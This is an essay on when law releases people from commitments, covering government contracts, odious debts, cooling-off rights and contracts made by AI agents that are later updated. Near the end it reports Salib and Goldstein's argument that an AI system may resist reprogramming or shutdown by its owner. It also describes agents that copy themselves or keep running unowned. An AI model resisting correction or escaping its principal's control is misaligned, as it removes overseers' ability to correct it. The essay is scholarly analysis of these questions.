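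In *United States v. Winstar Corp.* (1996), seven U.S. Supreme Court justices held the government liable for breach of contract. Justice David Souter's main opinion noted that the thrifts were not asking for an exemption from the new law. The lottery company, by contrast, had wanted to keep running lotteries. The thrifts accepted that the regulators could not bind Congress, and "possibly could not even bind their future selves". But the regulators could promise to pay if the rules changed, and Souter read the contracts as containing that promise.

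Like William Wilde, who could dismiss his arbitrator but had to pay £20, Congress kept its freedom, but the thrifts could claim their losses.

The government argued that a contract should restrict its later choices only if the contract does so in unmistakable terms, and the two dissenters largely agreed. Souter answered that such a rule would put almost every government contract in doubt. Contractors would charge more to deal with a government that could escape a contract by passing a law, just as lenders charge more when bankruptcy is easier. He conceded that having to pay damages might discourage Congress from passing useful regulations. But if the government didn't pay, the few who had trusted its promise would bear the cost of a law meant to benefit everyone.

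### A usurper's contracts

Even after a revolution, the new government normally inherits the old one's debts under international law. In the words of the American jurist John Bassett Moore, "though the government changes, the nation remains". After Napoleon's fall, the restored French monarchy compensated foreigners for losses his government had caused.

Costa Rica tested the rule after its secretary of war, Federico Tinoco, seized power in January 1917. He held an election, which he won by some 61,000 votes to 259, and brought in a new constitution. His government fell in September 1919. In August 1920 the restored government passed a law annulling every contract the executive had made with private parties under Tinoco. Britain objected on behalf of an oil company with a concession covering half the country and the Royal Bank of Canada, which wanted repayment of 998,000 colones (the local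 currency).

The two governments asked William Howard Taft, the Chief Justice of the United States, to arbitrate. His award, *Aguilar-Amory and Royal Bank of Canada claims* (1923), rejected Costa Rica's general defences. Tinoco had broken the constitution of 1871, but Taft thought it contradictory to expect a revolution to obey the constitution it overthrows. Britain had never recognised Tinoco's government, but it could still bring claims later. Tinoco's contracts could bind Costa Rica after he had gone because he had actually governed the country, peacefully and without a rival, for two years.

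Both claimants nevertheless lost most of what they wanted. Taft traced the bank's money to two payments of $100,000, made in August 1919 when the regime was visibly collapsing. One went to Tinoco for "expenses of representation" on a trip abroad. The other went to his brother, supposedly for four years' salary and expenses as minister to Italy. Taft found that the bank knew the money was for the brothers rather than for any proper government purpose, so it could not collect from the country.

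The brother was killed before he could leave, and Costa Rica later obtained a $100,000 mortgage over his estate. Taft awarded the mortgage to the bank, reasoning that Costa Rica could hardly disown the payment and also keep the proceeds.

The oil concession was invalid under Tinoco's own constitution, which required both chambers of Congress to approve tax measures in joint session. The concession limited the company's future taxes, but only one chamber had approved it. Tinoco's government could have escaped the contract on that ground, so its successor could too.

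### Odious debts

Four years after the award, the Russian émigré jurist Alexander Sack published a treatise on what happens to public debts when states change. Sack accepted that new governments normally inherit these debts, but made an exception for those he called odious. He argued that when a despot borrows to strengthen the regime or suppress the population, and not for the needs of the state, the loan is the regime's personal debt and lapses when the regime falls. Later writers usually reduce the doctrine to three conditions: the people did not consent to the loan, they did not benefit from it, and the lender knew both facts.

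Writers often discuss the doctrine alongside Tinoco's case, as New Jurist's *The Cracks of Peaceful Regime Change* does, but the award gives the doctrine only limited support. Taft did hold the lender's knowledge against it, but he would have enforced an honest loan to the same usurper for ordinary public spending. His ruling on the bank needs no special doctrine about despots, since a lender who knows that a director is borrowing in the company's name to pay for a holiday also cannot expect the company to repay the loan.

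No international court has released a state from a debt on Sack's theory alone. One difficulty is deciding what a loan paid for. Suppose a dictator borrows $100 million to build a port that the treasury would otherwise have funded, and spends the treasury's $100 million on the secret police. The lender can show that its money built the port, but the loan also freed the money for the secret police. There is also no agreed body to decide which governments are despotic, and creditor governments have little reason to create one.

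New governments rarely invoke the doctrine of odious debt themselves, because they need to borrow. South Africa's first democratic government kept paying the apartheid state's debts. American officials raised the doctrine after the fall of Saddam Hussein. In 2004 the Paris Club of creditor governments agreed to cancel 80 percent of what Iraq owed its members, but it based the decision on what Iraq could afford.

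The moral argument for releasing a country from a dictator's debts is still strong, and it differs from a company's complaint about its former directors. Shareholders choose the board, can sell their shares and ordinarily lose no more than they invested. People living under a dictator did not choose the borrower and may pay the debt through their taxes for decades. They are more like the two German daughters whose mother ran up business debts in their names. But the German limit on liability applies only once, at eighteen, and lenders can anticipate it. A country may have several revolutions, and a new government that decided for itself which debts were odious could be tempted to include debts that were only inconvenient.

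In 2006 the economists Seema Jayachandran and Michael Kremer proposed a way round this. An international body would declare a regime odious in advance, and only loans made after the declaration would be unenforceable against its successors. Lenders would know before lending whether the debt would bind a later government, and a new government could not invent the objection afterwards. The United States had taken a similar step against Tinoco. In February 1917 it warned its citizens that it would not support any claims arising from business with the people who had overthrown Costa Rica's government. Britain, as Taft noted, gave its subjects no such warning.

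## What the reasons for release share and where they differ

A testator can rewrite a will for any reason, while a new government normally has to pay its predecessor's debts. Most other releases come with conditions. The cooling-off right, for example, lets shoppers cancel some purchases without giving a reason, but only within a few days.

| Commitment | What triggers release | Who may use it | Still owed | Who bears the loss | Advance waiver | Can the person bound trigger it at will? |
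|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minors' contracts (US) | Being under eighteen at signing | The minor, until a reasonable time after turning eighteen | Any goods that remain, the fair value of necessaries and, in some states, a charge for use | The seller | Only with a court's approval, for some contracts | No, but a minor is free to cancel or not |
| Personal debts (US) | A bankruptcy court's discharge | An honest individual debtor | Non-exempt property or years of payments, plus child support and some other debts | Unsecured creditors | No, though a debtor can reaffirm a debt after filing | Partly, at a price |
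| Wills | A change of mind and, in England, marriage | The testator | Nothing, unless the testator also made a contract or a promise that someone relied on | The disappointed beneficiary | Not in the will, though a separate contract can bind the property | Yes |
| Work | Refusing to do it | The worker | Damages, and sometimes a duty not to work for a rival | The employer, if damages fall short | No | Yes |
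| Embryo agreements (some US states) | One partner no longer agrees | Either partner | Usually nothing | The partner who wanted to keep to the agreement | No | Yes |
| Company debts (US) | A reorganisation plan that a court confirms | The company | Whatever the plan provides | Creditors and, usually, the old shareholders | Generally no | Partly, since creditors vote |
| Government contracts (US) | A new law | The legislature | Damages, if the government took on the risk of a change in the law | Taxpayers, or the other party if it gets no damages | A state can promise to pay, but cannot sell its power to protect the public | Yes |
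| Cooling-off purchases | Notice within three business days (US) or fourteen days (EU) | The buyer | The goods | The seller, and other customers through prices | No | Yes |

Courts rarely ask why someone wants to be released. An employee can leave for higher pay, and a testator may change a will because they no longer like a nephew.

People who can trigger a release whenever they like usually have to pay for it, unless the other side has little to lose. An employee who quits early owes damages. A testator who changes a will owes nothing, but the person cut out of it has usually given nothing either. Minors get better terms than employees, but their release depends on their age when they made the contract, which they can't change later. Embryo agreements are the exception, because in the states that release either partner, one of them can back out at any time, pay nothing and leave the other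 with no chance of having a genetic child.

### Cooling-off rights

The American cooling-off rule began as a response to door-to-door salesmen. Witnesses at hearings in 1971 pointed out that customers cannot escape a salesman by walking out of their own homes, and that many are too polite to make him leave. *Written Notice of Cooling-Off Periods* (Sovern, 2014) reproduces a sales script from Senate hearings in 1968. In the script, the visitor denies being a salesman and offers the family a free encyclopaedia if they pay nine cents a day for ten years to keep it up to date. The visitor then nudges them into paying the total, about $330, within two years.

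The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has enforced a three-day cooling-off rule since 1974. The regulation, reproduced in eCFR's *The Rule*, lets a buyer cancel until midnight on the third business day after the sale. The seller must then refund the money within ten business days, and the buyer must let the seller collect the goods in much the same condition as they arrived. The contract may not waive the right to cancel. Since the FTC's *Trade Regulation Rule Concerning Cooling-Off Period for Sales Made at Homes* (2015), the rule has covered sales of $25 or more at the buyer's home and $130 or more at other places away from the seller's usual premises.

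People in the European Union who buy online have fourteen days to withdraw under *Directive 2011/83/EU of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2011). For goods, the period runs from delivery. Mankowski (2012), in *Right of Withdrawal*, explains that buyers should be able to reconsider without the seller's influence and to examine what they could not inspect before ordering.

Since 19 June 2026, online traders have also had to provide a withdrawal function (De Smedt, 2026, *New EU Rules On Withdrawing From Online Contracts*). The buyer clicks "withdraw from contract here", identifies the purchase and clicks "confirm withdrawal", and the trader must then acknowledge the message (EU Monitor, *Legal provisions of COM(2022)204*). The function makes the existing right easier to use but doesn't extend the withdrawal period. According to ECC-Net's *New law makes it easier to cancel online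 purchases*, the requirement also applies to businesses outside the EU that sell to consumers there, but not to telephone or doorstep sales.

Americans rarely use their three-day right to cancel. In a 1981 survey of more than 1,400 consumers for the FTC, nobody reported using it. In a companion survey, executives put cancellations within three days at 0.3 percent of contracts. In 2010 Sovern's researchers telephoned 1,875 businesses, mostly home improvement contractors, and found 155 that gave customers cancellation notices and would answer questions. Of these, 35 percent said buyers never cancelled, and another 29 percent said fewer than one in a hundred did.

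Sovern suspects that buyers' right to cancel gives them only illusory protection. Some buyers who didn't cancel may have been content, but others may not have noticed the right or may have felt awkward about using it. Among sellers who gave only a written notice, 53 percent said buyers never cancelled, compared with 27 percent of those who also mentioned the right aloud. One seller avoided the subject because "psychologically you may induce a cancellation".

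German online shoppers send back far more. They returned 24.2 percent of their online purchases of goods in 2021, according to University of Bamberg research reported by trans.info. In a survey for the trade association Bitkom, reported by Transport Journal, women said they returned 12 percent of their orders and men 8 percent. These figures include returns under shops' own policies, so they overstate use of the legal right.

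The difference in timing probably explains some of the gap. A German buyer has tried on the shoes well before the fourteen days run out. An American who orders windows from a contractor on Monday must decide whether to cancel by midnight on Thursday, before anyone has made them. In the 1981 consumer survey, about four in five buyers received their goods only after the three days had passed. People also have less use for the right if they took their time before signing. Consumer Affairs Victoria's *Cooling-off periods in Victoria*, an Australian government study, reports that consumers rarely cancel when a long time passes between starting a transaction and signing the contract.

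### Five reasons for release

Poor judgement at the time of signing is a good reason for releasing minors and for the American doorstep rule. It also explains why borrowers cannot waive a bankruptcy discharge. But adults often judge badly and courts still hold them to their contracts, as happened to the buyers of the restaurant in Joplin. Other rules release people who judged well. A testator who spent a month with a lawyer can revoke the will the next day, and no court will order a well-advised singer to sing. Iowa lets partners out of embryo agreements however carefully they made them. Company directors and legislators ought to be good at judging contracts, so this reason hardly applies to them. It applies only partly to online shoppers in the EU, since even a careful buyer cannot feel a fabric before ordering it.

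A person with weak self-control may know what is sensible and still not do it. Kuklin quotes the legal scholar Guido Calabresi, who imagined voting for compulsory medical insurance as protection against a moment when "the trip to Florida looks like an awfully good idea". This reasoning also fits a child's purchase during a game, a credit card spree or a doorstep sale.

Elsewhere, weak self-control can be a reason against release. If lawmakers were mainly worried about impulsive decisions, they would make wills harder to change, because a father can disinherit his daughter after one quarrel. They might also make employees wait a week before resigning. In an embryo dispute, it is hard to tell which of a person's two decisions was impulsive. Companies seldom take on debt, and legislatures seldom pass statutes, because of weak self-control.

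The freedom to revise one's life explains the rules on work, wills and embryos much better. It also fits bankruptcy, which stops old creditors from claiming future wages. But it cannot explain why a minor can return a guitar or a shopper can return a kettle, because neither purchase interferes with anyone's plans. It also often supports only a partial release, as when an employee may quit but still owes damages.

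The argument that people need room to revise their lives does not apply to companies, but a similar one applies to legislatures. Bagchi compares people with democracies, which need stable constitutions to carry out long projects but must also answer to their present voters. The need to answer to present voters is a fair reason to let a new Congress change the law, but it does not settle whether the Treasury should compensate those who had a contract with the government.

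Domination is power over people who cannot easily get away. Justice Jackson was concerned about it in *Pollock*, and this concern explains why a worker cannot waive the right to leave. The same concern applies to the assignment of Hunt's future wages, to adults who exploit minors and to the salesman who will not leave. It also supports the moral case against paying a dictator's debts.

Domination does not explain every case of release, however. An aunt can revoke a will that names her nephew, though he has no power over her, and customers can cancel an order from an online shoe shop that has little power over them. Domination also doesn't explain why a reorganised company can shed a bank loan or why a legislature can change the law. In embryo disputes, the concern applies to both sides, because a former spouse who can make the other a genetic parent has an unusual power, but so does one who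 can block the other's last chance of having a child.

Insurance against misfortune explains the least. It fits bankruptcy and partly fits wills, since a grandmother who can revoke a gift can spend the money on a care home. But insurers do not normally cover losses that customers can cause at will. An employee who resigns for better pay has suffered no misfortune, and neither has a legislature that changes its policy. A partner may object to the use of embryos when the only misfortune is the end of the relationship. A minor whose truck breaks down gets something like an insurance payment, but could also have claimed a refund if the truck had run perfectly. Free returns resemble insurance against shoes that do not fit, but a shopper can also order three sizes planning to return two.

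None of the five reasons explains company reorganisation very well, because it is justified by the creditors' interests rather than the debtor's. Among releases that protect people, the freedom to revise one's life applies most widely, while domination best explains why workers cannot sign away their protection.

### Release without a changed self

The law does not seem to follow the bolder theory that a promise should lose its force because the person who has to perform it is no longer the person who made it. Courts almost never ask for evidence that the person has changed. Someone who buys a vacuum cleaner on Monday and cancels on Wednesday is plainly the same person, and so is an eighteen-year-old who backs out of a purchase after finding a cheaper guitar.

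People usually stay bound by their commitments even when they have really changed. In Kronman's example, a religious convert who agreed to supply pork before converting must still supply it or pay damages. Similarly, a borrower who has become much kinder and wiser still owes the bank.

The timing of most releases also conflicts with the theory. People change more in ten years than in ten days, so under the theory release should become easier as a commitment ages. Yet cooling-off rights end within days, and the right to disaffirm lapses soon after a minor turns eighteen. A borrower in the twenty-ninth year of a mortgage is still fully liable for the remaining debt. California's seven-year limit on personal service contracts is an exception, but it applies whether or not the worker has changed.

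A defender of the theory could say that lawmakers rely on rough signs of change because judges cannot measure the change itself. Marriage and divorce, which cancel some or all of a will in England, look like such signs. But those rules assume only that someone now wants different people to inherit, and a person can want that without having become someone else. The embryo cases come closest to fitting the theory, but a right not to become a parent explains most of them without it.

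### Bagchi's case for changing one's mind

Bagchi defends changing one's mind without claiming that the person who made the promise has become someone else. She compares the issue to collecting a car from a garage, where a driver may wonder whether the attendant has brought the right car, or whether the car is in the same condition as before. Bagchi is asking the second kind of question. The promisor is still the same person, but their values and plans may have changed.

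She starts from the usual defence of promises, that they let people decide for themselves what they owe. That ability matters because moral agents act on reasons they accept as their own. But people have limited knowledge and reason imperfectly, so they should expect some of their values to be mistaken and keep revising them. Otherwise they would be "mere vessels" for values a former self chose. Even a sensible promise therefore has a drawback, because it may require someone to act on values they have since rejected for good reasons.

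The legal philosopher Dori Kimel had given a more reassuring account of promising. He thought that people mostly change their minds about passing and trivial matters, that they can hedge their promises, and that friends ought to release one another from promises that become too burdensome. Bagchi doubts that people revise only trivial decisions, since they also abandon relationships and life plans. Hedging does not help them, because they would have had to add the hedge when they made the promise, and they may have seen no need for it then. A friend may feel obliged to release someone who has fallen ill, but hardly someone who has decided that the friendship is worthless.

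People also disagree about how constant they want to be, and some see personal growth where others would see unreliability. In private life, anyone who dislikes being tied down can make fewer promises. Contracts are harder to avoid, since few people can rent a home or hold a job without one. Bagchi concludes that a liberal state, which should not take sides between reasonable ways of living, must justify enforcing contracts on the basis of other people's interests, not as a way to make people constant.

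Bagchi rejects the idea that courts should hold people to contracts for their own sake, but she accepts that people cannot walk away from contracts whenever they like. She says that an interest in changing our minds "does not generate a right to harm others".

Bagchi's argument fits well with the rule against ordering employees to stay in a job. Damages protect the employer, while an order to stay would force the employee to live by a plan they had given up. The argument also fits the rule against recovering avoidable losses, which makes it cheaper for people to change their plans. Bagchi suggests that American bankruptcy law is lenient because Americans admire people who reinvent themselves, though she calls this speculation. But her argument gives little support for fully refunding a minor who has only found a better price.

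### Counterparties' plans and who pays

The other party to a commitment also has plans. Suppose a woman leaves an office job to open a café and signs a one-year contract with a baker to supply it for $2,000 a month. After three months, the baker decides that baking for profit is a waste of a life and enters a monastery. The cheapest replacement charges $2,300 a month, so the café loses $2,700 over the remaining nine months. The baker may be exercising moral agency, but the café owner also exercised it when she gave up her job, so the value of revising one's commitments cannot determine which of them should bear the loss.

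If the baker pays the $2,700, both can get on with their lives. But if the café owner has to spend $1,500 on legal fees to collect it, the baker's change of mind has still cost her more than half of that payment. Bagchi defends such shortfalls but admits that her theory provides no way to divide the costs. Her defence is hard to reconcile with her concession about harming others, because the $1,500 is a harm to the café owner.

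Shawn Bayern's mostly favourable Jotwell review of Bagchi's article adds the difficulty that cynical self-interest can also make people want to escape their commitments. The baker might have left for a customer who paid more, and a judge who cannot tell the two motives apart has to offer the same terms to a baker with either one.

Businesses that can predict a release will try to pass on its cost. In Ecommerce News' *Germans returned 487 million items last year*, University of Bamberg researchers estimate that returns to German online shops cost €5.46 billion in one year, or €19.51 per returned shipment. Customers bear part of this through higher prices, and retailers bear part through lower profits. One parcel in six came back, so a shop that passed on the whole cost would have to charge about €3.90 more for each parcel kept. People who never use their right to return goods also pay the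 higher prices. In the Bitkom survey, 26 percent of online shoppers returned nothing.

Cooling-off rights can also harm people who are not party to the purchase. *Cooling-Off Hot Deals* argues that the EU cooling-off right encourages some shoppers to order too freely, and that the extra packaging and transport harm the environment. *Model-based Evaluation of Cooling-Off Policies* (Michel and Stenzel, 2019) models consumers who wrongly expect their tastes to stay the same, and finds that a compulsory cooling-off period does not always make them better off.

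Release without compensation is easiest to defend when the counterparty deals with thousands of people and can build the risk into its prices, or when release costs it very little. An online shop can spread the cost of returns over millions of parcels. The café owner, who had one baker, could not spread a loss that way, and neither can a woman who fertilised all her eggs with her partner's sperm if he changes his mind. Cooling-off rights often meet one of the two conditions. More than four-fifths of the businesses that answered Sovern's question about cost said that the right to cancel had cost them nothing or very little. Under the majority rule on minors' contracts, the seller's size makes no difference, so Lemke had to refund Halbman in full for one used car, just as a national chain of dealers would have.

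## Who is bound when an AI agent is updated

Suppose a hotel uses an AI agent to buy supplies. In January the agent agrees to buy 500 towels a month from a textile company for a year at $4 each. In July the hotel updates the agent, and the new version picks a cheaper supplier. Under present law the hotel is still bound by the January agreement because it is the agent's principal, the person or company on whose behalf the agent acts. Some scholars want AI-run entities to owe debts of their own. Under those proposals, what carries over from the old version to the new one would matter more.

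### What an update can change

An update is any change to an agent's model, training, instructions or memory after the agent has made a commitment. The hotel might give the agent a new instruction, such as to buy only organic cotton. The developer might train the model further, which could change how it weighs price against quality even though nobody at the hotel asked for that. The hotel might replace the model but keep the memory, so the new model has the old one's notes on the towel contract. If the memory is lost, the agent has no record of the contract. If the hotel copies the agent to run three branches, each copy has a record of having made the contract.

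*Runtime-Independent Persistent Agents* (Zhao and Zhao, 2026) names most of these changes. It defines a lasting agent as a record of its identity, a private memory, and a "body" of code, prompts, tools and policies. Under this definition, the model is a replaceable part, like the computer it runs on, so an agent can survive a change of model.

| Operation | What happens | Example at the hotel |
|---|---|---|
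| Restart | The agent starts again in the same setup | The server reboots overnight |
| Migration | The agent gets a new model, computer or chat channel | The hotel switches to another company's model |
| Evolution | Someone makes an approved change to the agent's body | The hotel adds new purchasing rules |
| Identity update | Someone makes an authorised change to the identity record | The hotel rewrites the agent's stated values |
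| Replication | The same saved agent runs in several places at once | Three branches each run a copy |
| Descent | A copy becomes a separate agent with its own memory | A rival hotel buys a copy and runs it independently |

The table has no row for further training, but it would presumably count as migration, since a retrained model replaces the old one. One condition for a valid migration is that it may add to an agent's memory but must not silently reset it, so losing the memory breaks that condition.

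An update can lose a promise even if the agent's memory carries over to the next model. In this design, chat transcripts are only raw records, and a commitment enters memory only if the agent's rules save it there. If the agent agreed in a chat to buy the towels and the rules did not save that agreement, the next model starts without it.

An update can also lead an agent to make the same commitment twice. Suppose the connection fails just after the agent orders 500 towels, and the hotel then changes the model. The new model cannot determine whether the order arrived, so it may send another. Zhao and Zhao propose that the agent record what it is about to do, under a unique key, before it acts. The supplier's system can then detect a repeat or confirm that the first order went through. If the system can do neither, the agent must stop.

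Zhao and Zhao moved a working agent from a laptop to a desktop and back, replaced OpenAI's Codex with Anthropic's Claude Code, and switched its chat channel from Slack to Telegram. Its identity, memory and 22 past task records survived. The agent had no unfinished work at the time, but in separate trials other agents carried simple arithmetic tasks from one setup to another and completed them. This is decent evidence that a record of the towel contract could survive a change of model, but it does not show that the new model would act on the record as the old one would have.

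People decide who may authorise a successor, unless they deliberately delegate the decision. During a migration, the old version loses its authority before the new one receives any, so that only one is authorised to act at a time. Having identical memories does not give a copy authority. But an outside service such as Slack does not check which version is authorised, so an unauthorised copy with working passwords could keep placing orders.

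In *Governable Individuals*, Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026) propose something similar for robots that keep learning. They tie a robot's identity to a signed statement of its purpose, its powers and who may update it. Learning within those limits leaves the identity unchanged, but a switch to a new model supplier requires the operator's signature. They point out that providers replace models on their own schedules without changing the name, so a business may not know that its agent has a new model. Testing may not reveal the change either, since the paper's governance tests could not tell two leading models apart.

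### The principal still owes

The textile company does not need to know which model it dealt with, because its contract is with the hotel. Current US law does not recognise AI systems as legal persons with their own rights and duties (Alexander and Caviola, 2026), so the hotel's agent cannot be a party to the contract.

The main American statute on automated contracts is the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a 1999 model law that every state except New York has adopted. Under § 14, two computer programs can form a contract for the people who use them even if no human knew about it or reviewed the terms. A program and a human can also form a contract. The drafters' official comments treat the program as a tool whose user is responsible for the results. The drafters foresaw that programs might one day act autonomously, and left it to the courts to adapt the law.

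In 2024 the United Nations Commission on International Trade Law adopted a Model Law on Automated Contracting, which has no force until a country enacts it. It lets the parties agree on who an automated system's output is attributed to. If they have not agreed, the output is attributed to the person who uses the system to produce it. A surprising output can still bind that person, but the other party cannot rely on it if the user could not reasonably have expected it and the other party knew, or should have known, this. For example, a supplier that receives an order for 50,000 towels from a forty-room hotel should probably check with the hotel before shipping them.

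Neither law lets a principal out of a contract because its agent has since changed. Suppose the updated agent stops ordering from the textile company in July, and the company can sell the remaining 3,000 towels for only $3.20 each. The hotel owes the 80-cent difference on each towel, or $2,400, just as it would if it had hired a new purchasing manager. The textile company cannot back out because of the update either, although it could have asked for a clause letting it end the contract if the hotel changed models.

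The hotel owes the same even if the agent loses its memory, because the textile company has its own copy of the agreement. Copying the agent does not multiply the existing contract, but the copies can make new ones. If three copies each order 500 extra towels and nothing about the orders looks odd, the hotel may have to pay for all 1,500.

It is harder to say who is bound when an old copy of a hotel's AI agent keeps placing orders after the hotel has replaced it. A business can be bound by a former employee's order if the supplier reasonably believes that the employee still works there. A court would probably treat the old copy in much the same way if its passwords still worked, since the hotel could have cancelled them and the supplier could not.

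### State laws against AI personhood

Some American legislatures want to prevent the agent from becoming the debtor. Alexander and Caviola count twelve states where lawmakers have introduced bills against AI personhood since 2022. As of 1 September 2026, four had enacted them: Idaho, North Dakota, Utah and Tennessee. Idaho's law came first, before the release of ChatGPT, and also covers animals, inanimate objects and parts of the environment. Its supporters were mostly worried about rights for nature and animals.

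Newer bills in Missouri, Ohio and Wisconsin are more specific. They would declare that AI systems are not sentient and cannot, for example, own property, hold corporate office or bear responsibility for harm.

The four enacted laws change little for now, because the textile company could not have sued the hotel's agent anyway. They mainly stop judges from recognising AI personhood in future cases. Alexander and Caviola think this is premature, since legal status might help hold advanced agents to account. They also note that the laws leave open whether AI systems can run a company, which is already a legal person.

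### Argentina's bill for companies run by AI

President Javier Milei's government, which wants to replace Argentina's 1972 companies law, has proposed companies of roughly that kind. Existing Argentine law does not allow a company without people behind it, according to El Cronista, a business newspaper. But the opening article of the May draft, Poder Ejecutivo Nacional's *Ley General de Sociedades* (2026), still defined a company as one or more persons who organise themselves and commit to contribute to it.

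The bill would still create a "non-human corporation", run by AI agents or robots, that could sign contracts and hold assets without human shareholders. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Argentina's AI-run companies plan still can't do without humans* that even the most autonomous version would need a human legal representative for any act that requires a person's signature, and a human promoter with unlimited liability for the company's obligations at formation.

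If a company like this had bought the towels, the company would owe the money, and replacing all its models would not change that. But the promoter's liability, as Stanciuc describes it, would not obviously cover towels that the company ordered three years after it was formed. If it did not, the supplier would have to rely on the company's own assets.

Congress had not passed the bill by 27 September, when ABC Color's *Milei y su plan de crear un "laboratorio de impunidad artificial"* (2026) quoted experts who feared that it would let people escape responsibility. The minister responsible, Federico Sturzenegger, had defended it before a Senate committee in June. Muñoz (2026), in *Sturzenegger defendió la reforma que abre la puerta a empresas con IA*, lists objections about liability, state control, money laundering and jobs. Ybarra (2026), in *Senado*, reported in August that the committee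 had resumed its debate after a delay. According to El Día's *Reformar las reformas*, the government then decided to amend the bill, mainly the part on automated companies, so the rules on the representative and the promoter may change.

Daniel Vítolo, a former head of Argentina's company regulator, is less alarmed and says in Perfil's *Ex titular de la Inspección General de Justicia* (2026) that the media have given the non-human corporation more importance than the bill justifies.

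### Companies that people own and AI systems run

Present law works well when the counterparty can find a principal who can pay. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Count AIs*, imagine a case where such a principal is hard to find. A man lets an AI agent improve his home internet connection. The agent makes seventeen copies of itself, consults another company's model and sends out cheap open-source agents to examine nearby networks. Three months later, the FBI tells him that his home has been using a defence contractor's network. By then the open-source agents no longer exist, and nobody can establish who was behind the agent that approved the connection.

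The proposed solution is the "A-corp", short for algorithmic corporation. People own it and AI systems run it, but it holds property, makes contracts and faces lawsuits in its own name. When someone sets one up, an AI manager receives a secret digital key that lets it act for the company. The manager can give other agents more limited permissions, such as authority to spend up to $100. Anyone dealing with an agent can check its permission against a public registry, and investigators can trace the company to its human owners.

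Suppose the hotel creates an A-corp to do its buying, and the A-corp signs the towel contract. In July another company's model takes over as manager. The A-corp still owes the money because it is the party named in the contract, just as the furniture company still owes rent after its founders have left. The textile company doesn't have to work out whether the new model is the same agent as the old one. If the A-corp stops paying, a court can take money from its account, whichever model is in charge.

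Arbel and colleagues also think the new manager would have a reason to keep its predecessor's contracts, even if its goals were different. An AI system needs money and computing power to achieve almost any goal, and the A-corp's property supplies both. If the A-corp breaks a contract and has to pay damages, the manager has fewer resources.

That reason is weaker for a manager that is about to be replaced, or one with a short task that would use up all the A-corp's money. Arbel and colleagues expect A-corps that choose bad managers to go broke and disappear, leaving the better-run ones. This may improve A-corps in the long run, but it does not help a supplier who has already delivered towels to a badly run one.

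A supplier might even be worse off than under present law. When the hotel buys through an ordinary AI agent, all the hotel's assets are available to pay the bill. Suppose instead that the hotel's A-corp owes $15,000 for towels it has received and has only $5,000 left. The hotel ordinarily risks only what it invested in the A-corp, so the textile company could lose $10,000. A court could make the hotel pay if it had left the A-corp with too little money, mixed their funds or used the A-corp for fraud. Arbel and colleagues favour limited liability partly because it would encourage people to register their agents, but they would consider dropping it if it worked badly.

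An A-corp may also be easier to abandon than an ordinary company. The manager could set up a second A-corp, sell it the assets and put an exact copy of itself in charge. If the price was too low, creditors could challenge the sale. If the price was fair, a court would have to decide, as in the Hunter boots case, whether the buyer is the old business in a new form. Arbel and colleagues think the cost of registering and funding each A-corp would discourage managers from doing this.

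Wyoming and Tennessee already recognise organisations that can be governed by software rules, which are usually recorded on a blockchain. Tennessee denies personhood to AI systems but grants it to some organisations that software can manage. Delaware, by contrast, requires a corporation's directors to be human.

The legal scholar Lynn LoPucki has argued for banning businesses run by algorithms, because they would mostly be useful to criminals. Arbel and colleagues reply that registration would make such businesses easier to trace. They concede that criminals would not register voluntarily, so they want the law to require A-corps for AI agents that deal with the public, and to penalise businesses that deal with unregistered agents. A mandate is easier to justify for an agent that trades shares than for one that buys towels, and they suggest the law could start with high-risk fields such as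 finance and health care.

Another objection is that AI systems do not fear punishment. Arbel and colleagues answer that the systems need only respond to costs, as they already do when they choose a faster tool or move work to a cheaper computer. That is plausible, but a model that avoids a slow tool will not necessarily avoid a lawsuit that may come two years later. Alexander and Caviola take the idea seriously but think researchers need to do much more work to find out whether legal incentives would change how AI systems behave.

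### Contract rights for AI systems

Salib and Goldstein argue in *AI Rights for Human Safety* that advanced AI systems should themselves be allowed to make contracts, own property and sue for injuries. Their aim is to prevent a violent conflict between people and AI.

Suppose an AI system's goals overlap 40 percent with those of the company that owns it. The company would prefer a system whose goals overlap 80 percent, so it has a reason to reprogram the current one or shut it down. The system then has a reason to resist, which gives the company more reason to act quickly. This is a prisoner's dilemma, because each side does best by disabling the other first, even though both would prefer peace.

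A peace treaty would not solve it, because if one side broke the treaty by destroying the other, nobody would be left to sue. Salib and Goldstein hope instead for many small trades, in which people might, for example, offer computing power in return for a cancer treatment. Both sides gain from each trade, and both lose future trades if they fight. But Salib and Goldstein write that such contracts are "unenforceable at best" today.

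The argument holds only if people will still have something to sell. Salib and Goldstein reply that even an AI system better than people at everything would gain by leaving them the tasks on which its own time is least valuable. But the gains from this trade might be too small to make peace more attractive than conflict.

Updates create a further problem if the AI system is itself the debtor. Suppose it promises a hospital a year of drug research in return for computing power and uses that power, but its developer retrains it after six months. If the retrained system counts as a new debtor, the developer has cancelled the debt and the hospital has nobody to sue. If it counts as the same debtor, it still owes six months of research, even though the computing power served goals it may no longer have. Giving AI systems the right to make contracts does not settle which answer is correct. The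 question does not arise if an A-corp makes the promise, because the company owes the research whatever happens to the model.

Alexander and Caviola warn that companies could use AI personhood to avoid liability for harm their systems cause. They also worry that an AI system with property rights could accumulate wealth and power at people's expense, though they admit a powerful enough system might do so without any rights. They would rather restrict particular rights, such as voting or access to bank accounts, than rule out every kind of legal status for AI.

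### Personhood as a bundle of obligations

Legislatures could also give an AI system some of the duties of a person without the rest. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2025) describes personhood as a bundle of rights and duties that a society can separate. Property already works this way, since someone may have the right to use land but not to sell it. An AI system could likewise be allowed to make contracts and be liable to penalties without having a vote, and without anyone deciding whether it is conscious.

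Critics may object that personhood should depend on traits such as consciousness or rationality. Leibo and colleagues reply that this forces a choice between full human rights and none, a choice the law has often avoided. In 2017 New Zealand made the Whanganui River a legal person to protect it and to recognise its importance to local Māori, without claiming that it was conscious. But if some AI systems turn out to be conscious, giving them duties without any protection could wrong them.

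Each bundle needs what Leibo and colleagues call an address, a stable way to identify its holder and impose penalties. This could be an official registration or a digital identity. If the hotel's agent had its own registration and its debts were recorded there, it would still owe them after the hotel changed the model or the agent lost its memory.

Leibo and colleagues are particularly concerned with agents that have no owner. They imagine one that earns enough to pay for its own servers and keeps running for years after its owner dies. If that agent ordered towels and did not pay, the textile company might have no principal to sue.

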